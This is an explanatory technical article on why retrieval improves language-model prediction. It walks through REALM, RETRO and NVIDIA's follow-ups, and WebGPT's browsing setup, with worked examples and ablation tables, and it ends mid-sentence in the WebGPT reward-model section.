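# Why retrieval improves prediction: REALM, RETRO, WebGPT and the theories that explain them

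## Parametric prediction, retrieval, and the question to be explained

A retrieval-augmented model is a machine-learning model that searches a store of text, examples or past experience each time it makes a prediction, and uses the results. Most such models work with language, though researchers have also built them for images, protein structures and decision-making. An ordinary model has no such store and relies on what it learned in training, which is held in a fixed set of numbers. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), retrieval has become the default way to give a language model knowledge that its training did not supply. The reason a lookup helps is clear when the store holds something new, but much less obvious when it holds only text that the model already trained on.

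### Language models and their weights

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. Tokens are the short strings, often whole words or parts of words, that a program called a tokenizer splits text into. After "The capital of France is", a model might assign "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. To write a text, software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Answering a question works the same way, with the question as the start of the text.

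The model calculates the probabilities from the input in a long series of steps, mostly multiplication and addition. The learned constants in that calculation are the model's weights, or parameters. Small research models have tens of millions of them, and the largest models have more than a hundred billion. The weights start out as random numbers. During training, a program runs the model on real text, checks what probability it gave to each token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Training ends after billions or trillions of tokens, and the weights stay fixed from then on.

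A model holds a fact in its weights only in the sense that the weights produce the right probabilities when the fact is needed. There is no entry for "Paris" that an engineer could look up or correct, and the same weights are also used for many other facts, along with grammar, spelling and style. As Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, this makes updates expensive and sources hard to trace. Keeping knowledge in the weights also has advantages. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) notes that a lookup requires more storage, longer inputs and more computation, and slows the answer. It also suggests that a model may generalise better from facts in its weights, because it can relate them to one another.

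### Looking up a passage

The searchable collection is called the datastore, and the component that searches it is called the retriever. Older retrievers count the words that a question and a passage share. Many newer ones use embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. Such a retriever computes an embedding for every passage in advance. When a question arrives, it does the same for the question and returns the passages with the closest vectors, called the question's nearest neighbours.

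Suppose the question is "Which city hosted the 1920 Summer Olympics?" and the datastore holds three passages. The vectors below are invented and have only three coordinates, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. Let the question's embedding be (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Stored passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Antwerp hosted the Summer Olympics of 1920. | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
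| Paris hosted the Summer Olympics of 1924. | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.77 |
| The port of Antwerp lies on the river Scheldt. | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

The similarity here is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For the first passage, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

Without any passage, a small model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.45 and "Antwerp" 0.20, since Paris appears more often in text about the Olympics. With the first passage placed before the question, the same model with the same weights might give "Antwerp" 0.80. The second passage closely resembles the question but contains the wrong answer, so a retriever that returned it alone would probably make the prediction worse.

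The retriever can compare the question with each of three passages, but it needs a shortcut when there are billions. Chen and Shah (2018) survey the main shortcuts in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, including hashing schemes that tend to put similar vectors in the same bucket and trees that rule out large parts of the collection at each branch. These methods occasionally miss a true neighbour.

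### Two kinds of predictor

Write $x$ for the input and $\hat{y}$ for the prediction. A parametric model computes

$$\hat{y} = f(x),$$

where the weights fix the function $f$ once training ends. A retrieval-augmented model computes

$$\hat{y} = f(x, R(x)),$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of items that the retriever returns for $x$. In the Olympics example $x$ is the question and $R(x)$ contains the sentence about Antwerp. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, define language models with retrieval in this way. Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Retrieval-based Models*, use nearly the same notation for classifiers, where $R(x)$ holds labelled examples: inputs together with their correct answers.

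The notation doesn't specify how the model uses $R(x)$. The simplest method puts the retrieved text in front of the input, as above. REALM, an early system that trained the retriever and the language model together, also adds it to the input. RETRO feeds retrieved text into the model's intermediate layers, and other systems leave the model unchanged and adjust its output probabilities. The search can also take several steps. In WebGPT, the model issues search commands and chooses what to quote.

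### Perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers usually score a language model by the probability it gives to real text. Suppose a model reads "Antwerp hosted the Games" as four tokens, one per word, and gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss on a token with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the losses are 3, 2, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to this average, here $2^2 = 4$, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

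Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text. If another tokenizer cut the same phrase into six pieces, and the model still gave the whole phrase a total cost of 8 bits, the perplexity would fall to $2^{8/6} \approx 2.5$ with no improvement in prediction. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total cost by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The phrase has 24 bytes, counting spaces, so both models score 8/24, or about 0.33. In general,

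$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2(\text{perplexity}).$$

Papers often report the average loss in natural logarithms instead. For the four-token version, that loss is 1.386. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts it to bits per byte by dividing by $\ln 2$, which gives 2 bits per token, and then multiplying by tokens per byte, which gives 0.33 again.

Bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls it "tokenization-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered models that have learned nothing and give every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ the same probability. Encoding each token then takes $\log_2 V$ bits. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token and reduces the number of tokens per byte, but the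 two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000, even though none of the models could predict anything. It is therefore safer to compare a model with and without retrieval using the same tokenizer.

Predicting text better also does not guarantee more correct answers. The loss on a written answer depends partly on its format and wording, whereas a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. Singh and colleagues therefore measure the effect of retrieval at three levels: the probability of the correct answer alone, its probability relative to the other options, and whether the model picks it.

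### Nearest neighbours before deep learning

Prediction from similar past cases is much older than neural networks. Chen and Shah trace the idea to the *Book of Optics*, in which the scholar Alhazen used it in the early 11th century to explain how people recognise what they see. The statistical theory began with *Discriminatory Analysis* (1951), a report by Fix and Hodges for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine. They wanted to decide which of two populations a new observation came from, given a sample from each. The standard method assumed that both populations followed bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and it could go badly wrong when they did not. Fix and Hodges assumed nothing about the shape. Their method was to choose a number $k$, find the region around the new observation that holds the $k$ closest sample points, and compare the share of each sample that falls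 inside it. They proved that if $k$ grows with the samples, but more slowly, the rule ends up making the same decisions as the best rule for someone who knew both distributions exactly.

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that, with unlimited data, copying the label of the nearest stored example gives an average error over all queries of at most twice the lowest achievable. With that much data, the nearest example is almost identical to the query, so its label is like a second draw from the same distribution. If there are two possible labels and the less likely one has probability $p$ at that point, the best possible guess is wrong with probability $p$. Copying the neighbour's label is wrong whenever the two draws differ, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. For $p = 0.1$, copying is wrong with probability 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the best guess.

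The guarantee has two weaknesses that help explain why large parametric models took over. First, it assumes so much data that every query has a close neighbour. That is hopeless for raw photographs or sentences, which have so many dimensions that almost everything is far from everything else. Second, it needs a sensible measure of distance, and Chen and Shah remark that a poor choice can make prediction impossible. Deep networks learn from the data which features matter. They also grew steadily more accurate as engineers made them larger, and they don't need the training set once training is over. Methods based on stored examples kept some advantages, Basu and colleagues note, such as making knowledge easy to add and delete, but they were often less accurate. Modern retrieval combines the two approaches by searching for neighbours among embeddings produced by a deep network.

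### What retrieval changes

If adding a retriever to a language model lowers its perplexity, the retrieved facts may not explain the whole improvement, because the new model differs from the old one in at least three ways. It has more information available at the moment of prediction. It does more computation, because it has to process the retrieved passages as well as the question. It also computes a different kind of function.

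That last difference needs explaining because, with a fixed datastore, $f(x, R(x))$ is still a function of $x$, so a parametric model with enough weights could in principle compute it. But that model might need a great many weights and a lot of training to reproduce what a small model does with the right passage in its context. The retriever can supply entirely different text from one question to the next, and a larger datastore makes the overall function more complex without adding weights to the language model.

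The gain could come from any of the following, or from several at once:

- The datastore holds information that was absent from the training data.
- The datastore contains passages that overlap with the test text, and the model copies them.
- Rare facts are cheaper to keep in a datastore than in weights.
- The training data did contain the information, but the model cannot reliably recall it without a reminder.
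- The neighbours act as extra views of the input and make up for what is missing or unclear in it.
- A simple rule fitted to the neighbours works well near the query, even where no simple rule works everywhere (local learning).
- The longer input gives the model more computation to spend on each prediction.
- The system also learned from human demonstrations or ratings, as WebGPT did, and the baseline did not.

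Telling these apart requires a comparison that holds parameters, training data, computation and information fixed, and each is harder to fix than it sounds.

Running the same language model with and without retrieval keeps that model's parameters fixed, but a retriever that uses embeddings adds parameters of its own. Singh and colleagues trained language models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and the embedding model in their retriever has 8 billion. They used the same frozen retriever throughout, so it cannot explain differences between datastores. However, the system with retrieval has far more learned parameters than the system without it.

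For training data and information, the cleanest design draws everything from one corpus. Singh and colleagues built some datastores from the text that a model had trained on and others from text they had held out of its training. Let $L_0$ be the model's loss (its average prediction error, lower being better) without retrieval, $L_{\text{seen}}$ its loss with a datastore of training text, and $L_{\text{new}}$ its loss with held-out text. The total gain then splits into two parts:

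$$L_0 - L_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(L_0 - L_{\text{seen}})}_{\text{access benefit}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{seen}} - L_{\text{new}})}_{\text{novelty premium}}.$$

The access benefit is the gain that remains when the datastore contains only text the model trained on. The novelty premium is the further gain from unfamiliar text. This split is useful, but it addresses only the first explanation on the list. Extra computation, better recall and local learning could all contribute to the access benefit, as could copying if the training text overlaps with the test text.

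Using the same corpus for training and retrieval also doesn't quite make the information equal. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, but even their longest training run covered only 88% of their largest dataset. The full datastore therefore held text that the models had never processed, so the researchers ran a second test with a subset about the size of what training had covered. To check for copying, they ran another test after filtering out retrieved documents that shared word sequences with the test questions.

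Computation is the hardest of the four to control for. Fang and colleagues suggest that a longer input may help partly by giving the model more computation, regardless of what the added text contains. One control is to give the baseline random passages of the same length, so that it gets the extra computation without the relevant content. But irrelevant text can mislead a model, which would make retrieval look better than it is. Another control is to compare against a larger parametric model that does the same amount of computation per prediction, but then the number of parameters is no longer equal.

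## How REALM and RETRO train a model to use retrieved text

REALM (Google, 2020) and RETRO (DeepMind, 2021) both made retrieval part of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from ordinary text. Both became known for beating far larger models, but those comparisons changed several things at once, including the training data and the information available at prediction time. Less famous results in the same two papers, and in two later NVIDIA studies, are better evidence of what retrieval itself contributed.

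### REALM: averaging over passages

In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a model to fill in blanks. They hid a name or a date in a sentence from Wikipedia or news articles, and the model predicted the missing words from the text on both sides. Before each prediction, the model searched 13 million passages from English Wikipedia.

Let $x$ be the sentence with its blank, $y$ the missing words and $z$ a passage. REALM's prediction is

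$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x).$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the retriever picks passage $z$, and $p(y \mid z, x)$ is the probability that a second network, the reader, fills the blank correctly given that passage and the sentence. The passage is a latent variable, meaning that the training data have no labels for which passage is right. The model therefore averages $p(y \mid z, x)$ over all passages, weighting each by $p(z \mid x)$.

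As in the Olympics example, a passage's score $f(x,z)$ is the dot product of its embedding and the sentence's. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x,z)}}{\sum_{w} e^{f(x,w)}},$$

where the sum runs over every passage $w$ in the datastore.

In one of the REALM paper's examples, the model has to fill in the missing word "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle can be constructed with straightedge and compass "because 3 is a ___ prime". BERT, an earlier Google model that fills in blanks without retrieval, gave "Fermat" a probability of about $10^{-14}$. REALM found a passage saying that 257 is a Fermat prime and that a polygon with 257 sides can therefore be constructed. With that passage, the reader gave "Fermat" a probability of 1.0 after rounding. Averaged over the top eight passages, the probability was 0.129, because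 the retriever still put most of its weight on passages that did not help.

### How the retriever learns without labels

Training raises $\log p(y \mid x)$ for the correct $y$. To see what this does to the retriever, increase the score of a single passage $z$ slightly and leave the other scores alone. The softmax then moves probability towards $z$ and takes it from every passage in proportion to its current share:

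$$\frac{\partial p(z' \mid x)}{\partial f(x,z)} = p(z' \mid x)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[z'=z] - p(z \mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z'=z]$ is 1 if the two passages are the same and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $p(y \mid z', x)$ and adding up over all passages gives the effect on the prediction:

$$\frac{\partial p(y \mid x)}{\partial f(x,z)} = p(z \mid x)\,\big(p(y \mid z,x) - p(y \mid x)\big).$$

The derivative of a logarithm divides this by $p(y \mid x)$, which leaves

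$$r(z) = \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial f(x,z)} = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z,x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x).$$

Training raises the score of passage $z$ when $r(z)$ is positive, which happens exactly when $z$ makes the right answer more likely than it currently is on average across passages.

This example uses the sentence "___ hosted the 1920 Summer Olympics", the three passages from the earlier example, and a retriever that has not learned much yet. The probabilities are again invented.

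| Passage | Retrieval probability | Probability of "Antwerp" given the passage | $r(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp hosted the 1920 Games | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.386 |
| Paris hosted the 1924 Games | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.357 |
| Antwerp lies on the Scheldt | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.029 |

The average is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.35$. Only the first passage beats it, so only that score rises. The passage about the Scheldt loses ground even though it mentions Antwerp, because 0.3 is below the average. If each score moves by exactly $r(z)$, the retrieval probabilities become 0.45, 0.36 and 0.20, and the probability of "Antwerp" goes from 0.35 to 0.45. (In the real system all scores depend on the same weights, so a training step can't move one of them in isolation.)

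The retriever can therefore learn relevance from plain text instead of human judgements. Guu and colleagues show that if one passage makes the answer certain and all others make it impossible, the gradient is the same as if someone had labelled that passage correct.

### Keeping the index up to date

Summing over all 13 million passages at every step would take too much computation, so REALM sums over only the eight most probable. Finding them quickly requires an index of precomputed passage embeddings. But training changes the network that produces those embeddings, so the index is out of date after a single step.

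Guu and colleagues dealt with this by running two jobs in parallel. One trained the model. The other re-embedded all 13 million passages with a recent copy of the retriever's weights and sent back a new index about every 500 steps, or around 400 times over 200,000 training steps. Between rebuilds, the trainer used the old index only to choose candidate passages. It then recalculated their scores with the current weights, so the gradient was accurate for those passages.

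If the retriever begins by returning irrelevant passages, the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful signal. REALM avoids this by first training the retriever on a simpler task, matching sentences to the documents they came from. It also excludes the passage that contains the original sentence, because including it would reward the retriever for finding exact matches. It adds an empty passage to the candidates for blanks that need no outside knowledge.

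### What REALM's scores show

After pretraining the system, Guu and colleagues trained it on question answering. The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer, on two sets of questions that people had typed into Google.

| System | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, smallest version tested | 223 million | 27.0 | 29.1 |
| T5, largest version | 11.3 billion | 34.5 | 37.4 |
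| ORQA | 330 million | 33.3 | 36.4 |
| REALM, pretrained on Wikipedia | 330 million | 39.2 | 40.2 |
| REALM, pretrained on news | 330 million | 40.4 | 40.7 |

REALM, with 330 million parameters, beat the largest version of T5, which has about thirty times as many and answers from its weights alone. However, REALM's parameter count leaves out the Wikipedia text it searches for every question. T5 also generates its answers, whereas REALM extracts them from a passage, and T5 had the advantage of training on more than 100,000 reading-comprehension examples. The result shows that a small model with Wikipedia could beat a large one without it, but not how much of the difference came from retrieval.

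ORQA is a much closer match to REALM. It has the same size, question-answering data and training settings, and it also retrieves from Wikipedia, but it skips the joint pretraining. Because both systems retrieve, REALM's lead of six or seven points on Natural Questions measures the benefit of pretraining the retriever and reader together.

Guu and colleagues then changed one component at a time, using a separate set of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The last column gives the share of questions whose answer appeared in the top five retrieved passages before any training on questions.

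| Version | Exact match | Answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM's retriever, ORQA's reader | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| ORQA's retriever, REALM's reader | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| ORQA's retriever and reader | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Blanks at random tokens | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Blanks over random spans | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Index rebuilt 30 times less often | 28.7 | 15.1 |

REALM scores 6.9 points higher than ORQA. Its retriever alone adds 6.1 points and its reader alone adds 4.0, so the two gains overlap. The choice of blanks matters nearly as much, because the retriever can often learn from a hidden date but not from a hidden "the". Pretraining with an old index lowered the score below ORQA's.

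Replacing the datastore, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with a 2020 copy also changed what REALM predicted. The model could then name Jennifer Lawrence as the founder of a production company whose article dated from 2019. But it named Thatcher as the British prime minister with either copy, so some facts were still stored in its weights.

### RETRO: a frozen retriever for a trillion tokens

REALM rebuilds its index every few hundred training steps, which would be impractical for RETRO. RETRO's full datastore has about 28 billion entries, some 2,000 times as many as REALM's, and all of them would have to be embedded again each time. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a pretrained BERT with frozen weights as the retriever and trains only the part of the system that reads the results.

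RETRO builds its datastore by cutting a huge collection of web pages, books, news and code into chunks of 64 tokens. Each entry's key is the average of BERT's embeddings for the tokens in a chunk. Its value is the chunk itself, $N$, together with its continuation, $F$, which is the next 64 tokens in the original document.

RETRO is otherwise an ordinary next-token predictor. It processes text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, which it divides into chunks of 64. For each chunk, the system finds the entries with the closest keys (two during training). Because BERT never changes, the researchers could run all the searches for the training text in advance and store the results.

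A small network of two layers, the encoder, turns each retrieved text of 128 tokens into a list of vectors, one per token. It also takes account of the chunk that prompted the search, so the same neighbour can produce different vectors for different queries. The main network reads these vectors through an operation called chunked cross-attention, which the larger models apply in every third layer from the ninth onwards. Let $h$ be the main network's vector for the current token and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the encoder's vectors, written as rows. With two neighbours of 128 tokens each, $n$ is 256. The operation computes

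$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, y_j V, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(y_j K Q^\top h)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(y_i K Q^\top h)},$$

and adds the result to $h$. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned. The weights $a_j$ add up to 1, and they are large for the retrieved tokens that matter most to the current prediction. If the text has just reached "the Games of 1920 took place in", a high weight on the token "Antwerp" in a neighbour can carry that word's content into the prediction.

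A next-token predictor must not see the words it is about to predict, and a search that used those words as its query would leak them. RETRO therefore uses each chunk's neighbours only when predicting the next chunk. The neighbours of tokens 1 to 64 help predict tokens 65 to 128, whose own neighbours help predict tokens 129 to 192. The model predicts the first chunk without neighbours. It can already use a chunk's neighbours at that chunk's last token, because its output there predicts the first token of the next chunk. During training, RETRO also discards neighbours from the document the model is reading, because their continuation could be the text it has to predict.

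The continuations were more useful than the matching chunks. In tests on a smaller training run, retrieving both reduced the loss on web text from 0.987 to 0.822 bits per byte. The matching chunks alone gave 22% of that reduction, and the continuations alone gave 56%. This makes sense because the continuations show what came next in similar text.

### RETRO against its own baselines

Borgeaud and colleagues trained a model without retrieval alongside each RETRO model, using the same main network and training data. The scores are in bits per byte on C4, a large set of web pages.

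| Baseline parameters | RETRO parameters | Baseline | RETRO, retrieval off | RETRO, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 million | 172 million | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 368 million | 425 million | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 billion | 7.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Retrieval cut the loss by about 15% at every size. The paper compares this to making the model ten times larger. Consistent with this, the RETRO model with 425 million parameters does slightly better than the baseline with 7 billion. The encoder and the cross-attention add 30% to the parameters of the smallest model and 8% to those of the largest. These extra parameters can't explain the gain, since a baseline with more than twice as many parameters as the smallest RETRO model still has a higher loss, 0.92 against 0.82. With retrieval off, RETRO does as well as its baseline,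 so learning to use neighbours did not make it worse at predicting text without them.

The tenfold figure does not hold for other kinds of text. Borgeaud and colleagues also tested Wikipedia articles that people wrote or heavily edited in September 2021, after the datastore was complete. On these articles, the largest RETRO model improved on its baseline from 0.65 to 0.61. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.66, slightly worse than a baseline about five times its size, and the smallest model did slightly worse than a baseline about twice its size. On summaries of news articles, which depend almost entirely on the article the model is given, the largest model improved by only 0.02. On the Wikipedia benchmark WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 10.65 to 2.22, partly because copies of the test text remained in the datastore.

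Much of the gain on C4 also depended on a datastore far larger than anything the models had trained on. Each model trained on 419 billion tokens and, during training, RETRO retrieved from 600 billion. For the evaluation, the researchers switched to 1.75 trillion. With smaller datastores, the largest model scored as follows:

| Tokens in the datastore | Bits per byte on C4 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.78 |
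| 4 billion | 0.78 |
| 36 billion | 0.77 |
| 180 billion | 0.75 |
| 360 billion | 0.74 |
| 900 billion | 0.71 |
| 1.75 trillion | 0.66 |

The final doubling of the datastore brought more than 40% of the total gain. A datastore the size of the one used in training would have given between 0.71 and 0.74, or roughly a third to a little over half of the total gain. The comparison with the baselines is therefore fair in its training data, but it combines the benefit of being able to look up text with the benefit of having new text, because RETRO could retrieve a great deal that neither model had processed. A larger datastore is also more likely to contain near-copies of the test text.

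The smallest model improved with up to 10 neighbours and the largest with up to 40, although both had trained with two. Beyond those numbers, the scores got worse, perhaps because the additional neighbours were less relevant.

RETRO also describes a way to add retrieval to a finished model, called retrofitting. The researchers froze the original weights and trained only the encoder and the cross-attention, which made up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. This took 3% as many training sequences as the original pretraining, and the result came close to the performance of a RETRO model trained from scratch. Because the original weights stayed the same, the model behaved exactly as before with retrieval turned off.

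### The comparison with GPT-3

RETRO is best known for a different claim, that it performs comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 with 25 times fewer parameters. Those models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, were two of the largest language models of the time, each with more than 170 billion parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues report results on 16 subsets of the Pile, a benchmark that covers many kinds of text. RETRO had a lower loss than GPT-3 on 13 of them and a lower loss than Jurassic-1 on 10.

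But DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter baseline, which has no retrieval, also beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 16 subsets. The baseline is much smaller than GPT-3, so its training data probably suited the test better. That data included many books and a lot of code, and the baseline's advantage over GPT-3 was largest on old books and GitHub. Retrieval roughly halved the baseline's loss on those two subsets, from 0.80 to 0.40 on old books and from 0.42 to 0.20 on GitHub. Old books and popular code exist in many copies, and a datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens is likely to contain some of them. RETRO barely improved on its baseline on mathematics problems and chat logs.

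Jurassic-1 was harder to beat. Without retrieval, the baseline did so only on the two subsets made of books, so retrieval turned a loss on most subsets into a narrow win. But the 25-fold difference in parameters is weak evidence of how many parameters a datastore can replace, because the two models also differed in training data and in the text they had access to.

### NVIDIA's replication and its follow-up

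DeepMind did not release RETRO's code or weights. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, rebuilt it at NVIDIA with up to 9.5 billion parameters. They trained the rebuilt models and ordinary GPT models on the same 330 billion tokens for the same number of steps, and used the same text as the datastore. Because RETRO retrieved only from text that both kinds of model were trained on, its advantage over GPT comes almost entirely from having access to that text while predicting.

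With retrieval, perplexity on held-out text fell from 17.8 to 13.0 for the smallest model (148 million parameters), from 13.2 to 10.1 for the next (410 million), and from 10.2 to 8.1 at 1.5 billion. The two smaller RETRO models each narrowly beat the next larger GPT, which was about three or four times as large. That is still a large gain, but well short of tenfold. Adding retrieval took about 25% more GPU time.

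Retrieval barely improved results on other tasks. Without task-specific training, average accuracy on nine standard tests rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points, and the largest model's scores fell on five of the nine. The paper states that retrieval helps most on tasks that require knowledge, but on the two such tasks, the largest model's score rose by 3.4 points on one and fell by 1.7 on the other. The biggest gain was on a test of logical inference.

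The most revealing result came from question answering, where Wang and colleagues trained each system further on questions and gave it passages from a stronger retriever. They scored the systems by exact matches on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT without passages | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| RETRO, passages through the encoder | 40.9 | 59.9 |
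| GPT, passages in the prompt | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| RETRO++, best passage in the prompt, others through the encoder | 54.1 | 66.7 |

An ordinary GPT with passages in its prompt beat RETRO by ten points on Natural Questions. Placing the most important passage in front of the question worked better than delivering it through RETRO's separate mechanism for reading retrieved text. Pretraining with retrieval still seems to have helped, since RETRO++, a hybrid that also reads passages in its prompt, did best. But when neither system was trained on the questions, RETRO++ led the GPT by only about 1.5 points.

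In the follow-up, *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) took a GPT model with 43 billion parameters, already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, added RETRO's components, and continued training it with retrieval on another 100 billion tokens. They also continued training a control model on the same tokens without retrieval. Unlike DeepMind, they let all the weights change, which worked better in their tests. The retrieval model's perplexity was about as good as that of a GPT four times larger, and the advantage did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters. The whole procedure added only 2.58% to the GPU time.

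They then trained both models to follow instructions and tested them with the relevant passages in the prompt. In relative terms, the model trained with retrieval scored 7% higher on short questions and reading comprehension, 10% higher on longer answers and 16% higher on summaries. The gains varied a lot between datasets. Most of the gain on summaries came from one dataset, where the score rose by 39%, while the other two improved by less than 5%. On TriviaQA the gain was 0.3%.

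When Wang and colleagues removed the encoder and its cross-attention, the model did just as well, and on most tests slightly better. It was then a plain GPT with passages in its prompt, and it differed from the control only in its training on the last 100 billion tokens. They suggest that training with retrieval made the model better at using whatever is in its context. If so, part of the benefit of RETRO-style training is an ability to use context that remains in the model's weights without the encoder.

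### Pretraining with retrieval in 2025 and 2026

These scores are all out of date. REALM set a record of 40.4 on Natural Questions in 2020, and RETRO's own paper already lists a system that scored 54.7. Adding retrieved text to the prompt of a finished model has also largely replaced the method. Singh and colleagues group REALM and RETRO with Atlas, a 2022 model, as systems in which retrieval changes pretraining, and note that much of the later research uses retrieval only to make answers more factual at test time. In a typical example, Fang and colleagues put ten retrieved documents in the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, an existing model from Meta. Commercial developers teach models to search, but usually after pretraining. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, November 2026) still described pretraining as mostly the prediction of static text.

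NVIDIA's results suggest that a special encoder adds little once a model can use passages in its prompt. Putting passages in the prompt also works with any model and any search engine. Not every model can use them well, though. In the 2023 replication, putting a retrieved passage in front of an untuned GPT's input reduced its accuracy to about 24.5%, apparently because irrelevant text influenced its answers too much. Later models have had much more training in following instructions and using long inputs.

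Researchers still study pretraining with retrieval, mostly in small models. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn during pretraining to write a database query whenever they need a fact. The database returns the value, and the training loss excludes those tokens, so the model isn't trained to memorise them.

Ponkshe and colleagues apply a similar method to web search. A small model inserts search queries into ordinary documents, a word-matching search engine supplies results, and the new model trains on the combined text, again with no loss computed on the results. They trained models of 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters and gave each conventional baseline about the same computation, which neither DeepMind nor NVIDIA had done when training models from scratch. On questions that require knowledge, their 1.4-billion-parameter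 model matched or beat a 3.3-billion-parameter baseline. Their models kept an advantage even after they and the baselines were trained further on many examples of search, so adding search later did not fully make up for its absence from pretraining.

At equal computation, however, the gain in perplexity disappeared. In a test with 360 million parameters, the conventional model had a perplexity of 7.57 on held-out Wikipedia text (lower is better), and the search-trained model had 7.78 even with its own live searches. The search-trained model did better than the conventional one, with 7.44, only when it used queries and results from the pipeline that had prepared its training data. That pipeline kept results partly because they overlapped with the text to come, which no real search could do. The advantage on questions may also fade with size. When both kinds of model used the same queries from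 a stronger model, the search-trained ones did better at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but the conventional model did better at 3.3 billion.

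## Searching the web as an action: WebGPT and later search agents

REALM and RETRO read whatever passages an automatic search returns. WebGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2021, writes its own search queries, opens pages and picks out the lines it will use. People preferred its answers to those of human writers who had the same browser. But OpenAI introduced human feedback and repeated sampling along with the browser, and only one of its experiments comes close to isolating what browsing contributed.

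### How WebGPT browses

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) connected a language model to a text-only browser that sends queries to Microsoft's Bing. At each step, the model reads a text summary of the browser's current state, including the question, part of the current page and its past actions, and then writes one command.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
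| Click | Opens a link |
| Find | Jumps to the next place where a phrase occurs on the page |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves within the page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote | Saves an extract from the page as a reference |
| End | Stops browsing, then either starts the answer or skips the question |

The software carries out the command, updates the summary and gives it to the model with a fresh context, so the summary is the model's only memory of earlier steps. The software saves each quote with the title and domain of its page. Browsing stops when the model ends it, when the quotes reach a maximum length, or when the model reaches the limit on actions, which was 100 in the main tests. The model then receives the question and its saved quotes, and writes an answer that cites them.

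In the earlier notation, $R(x)$ is now a few extracts that the model itself selected. To prevent copying, the software removed results from Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and best-of-64

REALM could train its retriever by adjusting passage scores, but no gradient passes through Bing, so Nakano and colleagues used human demonstrations. Contractors answered about 6,000 questions using a graphical version of the same browser, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce the contractors' commands, a method called behaviour cloning. About 92% of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

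Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by models. They judged mainly whether reliable quotes supported each claim and whether the answer was useful, and did not research the facts themselves. At roughly 15 minutes per demonstration and 10 per comparison, the two datasets took more than 5,000 hours of work.

The comparisons served to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer with its references and gives a score $r$. The scores are scaled so that

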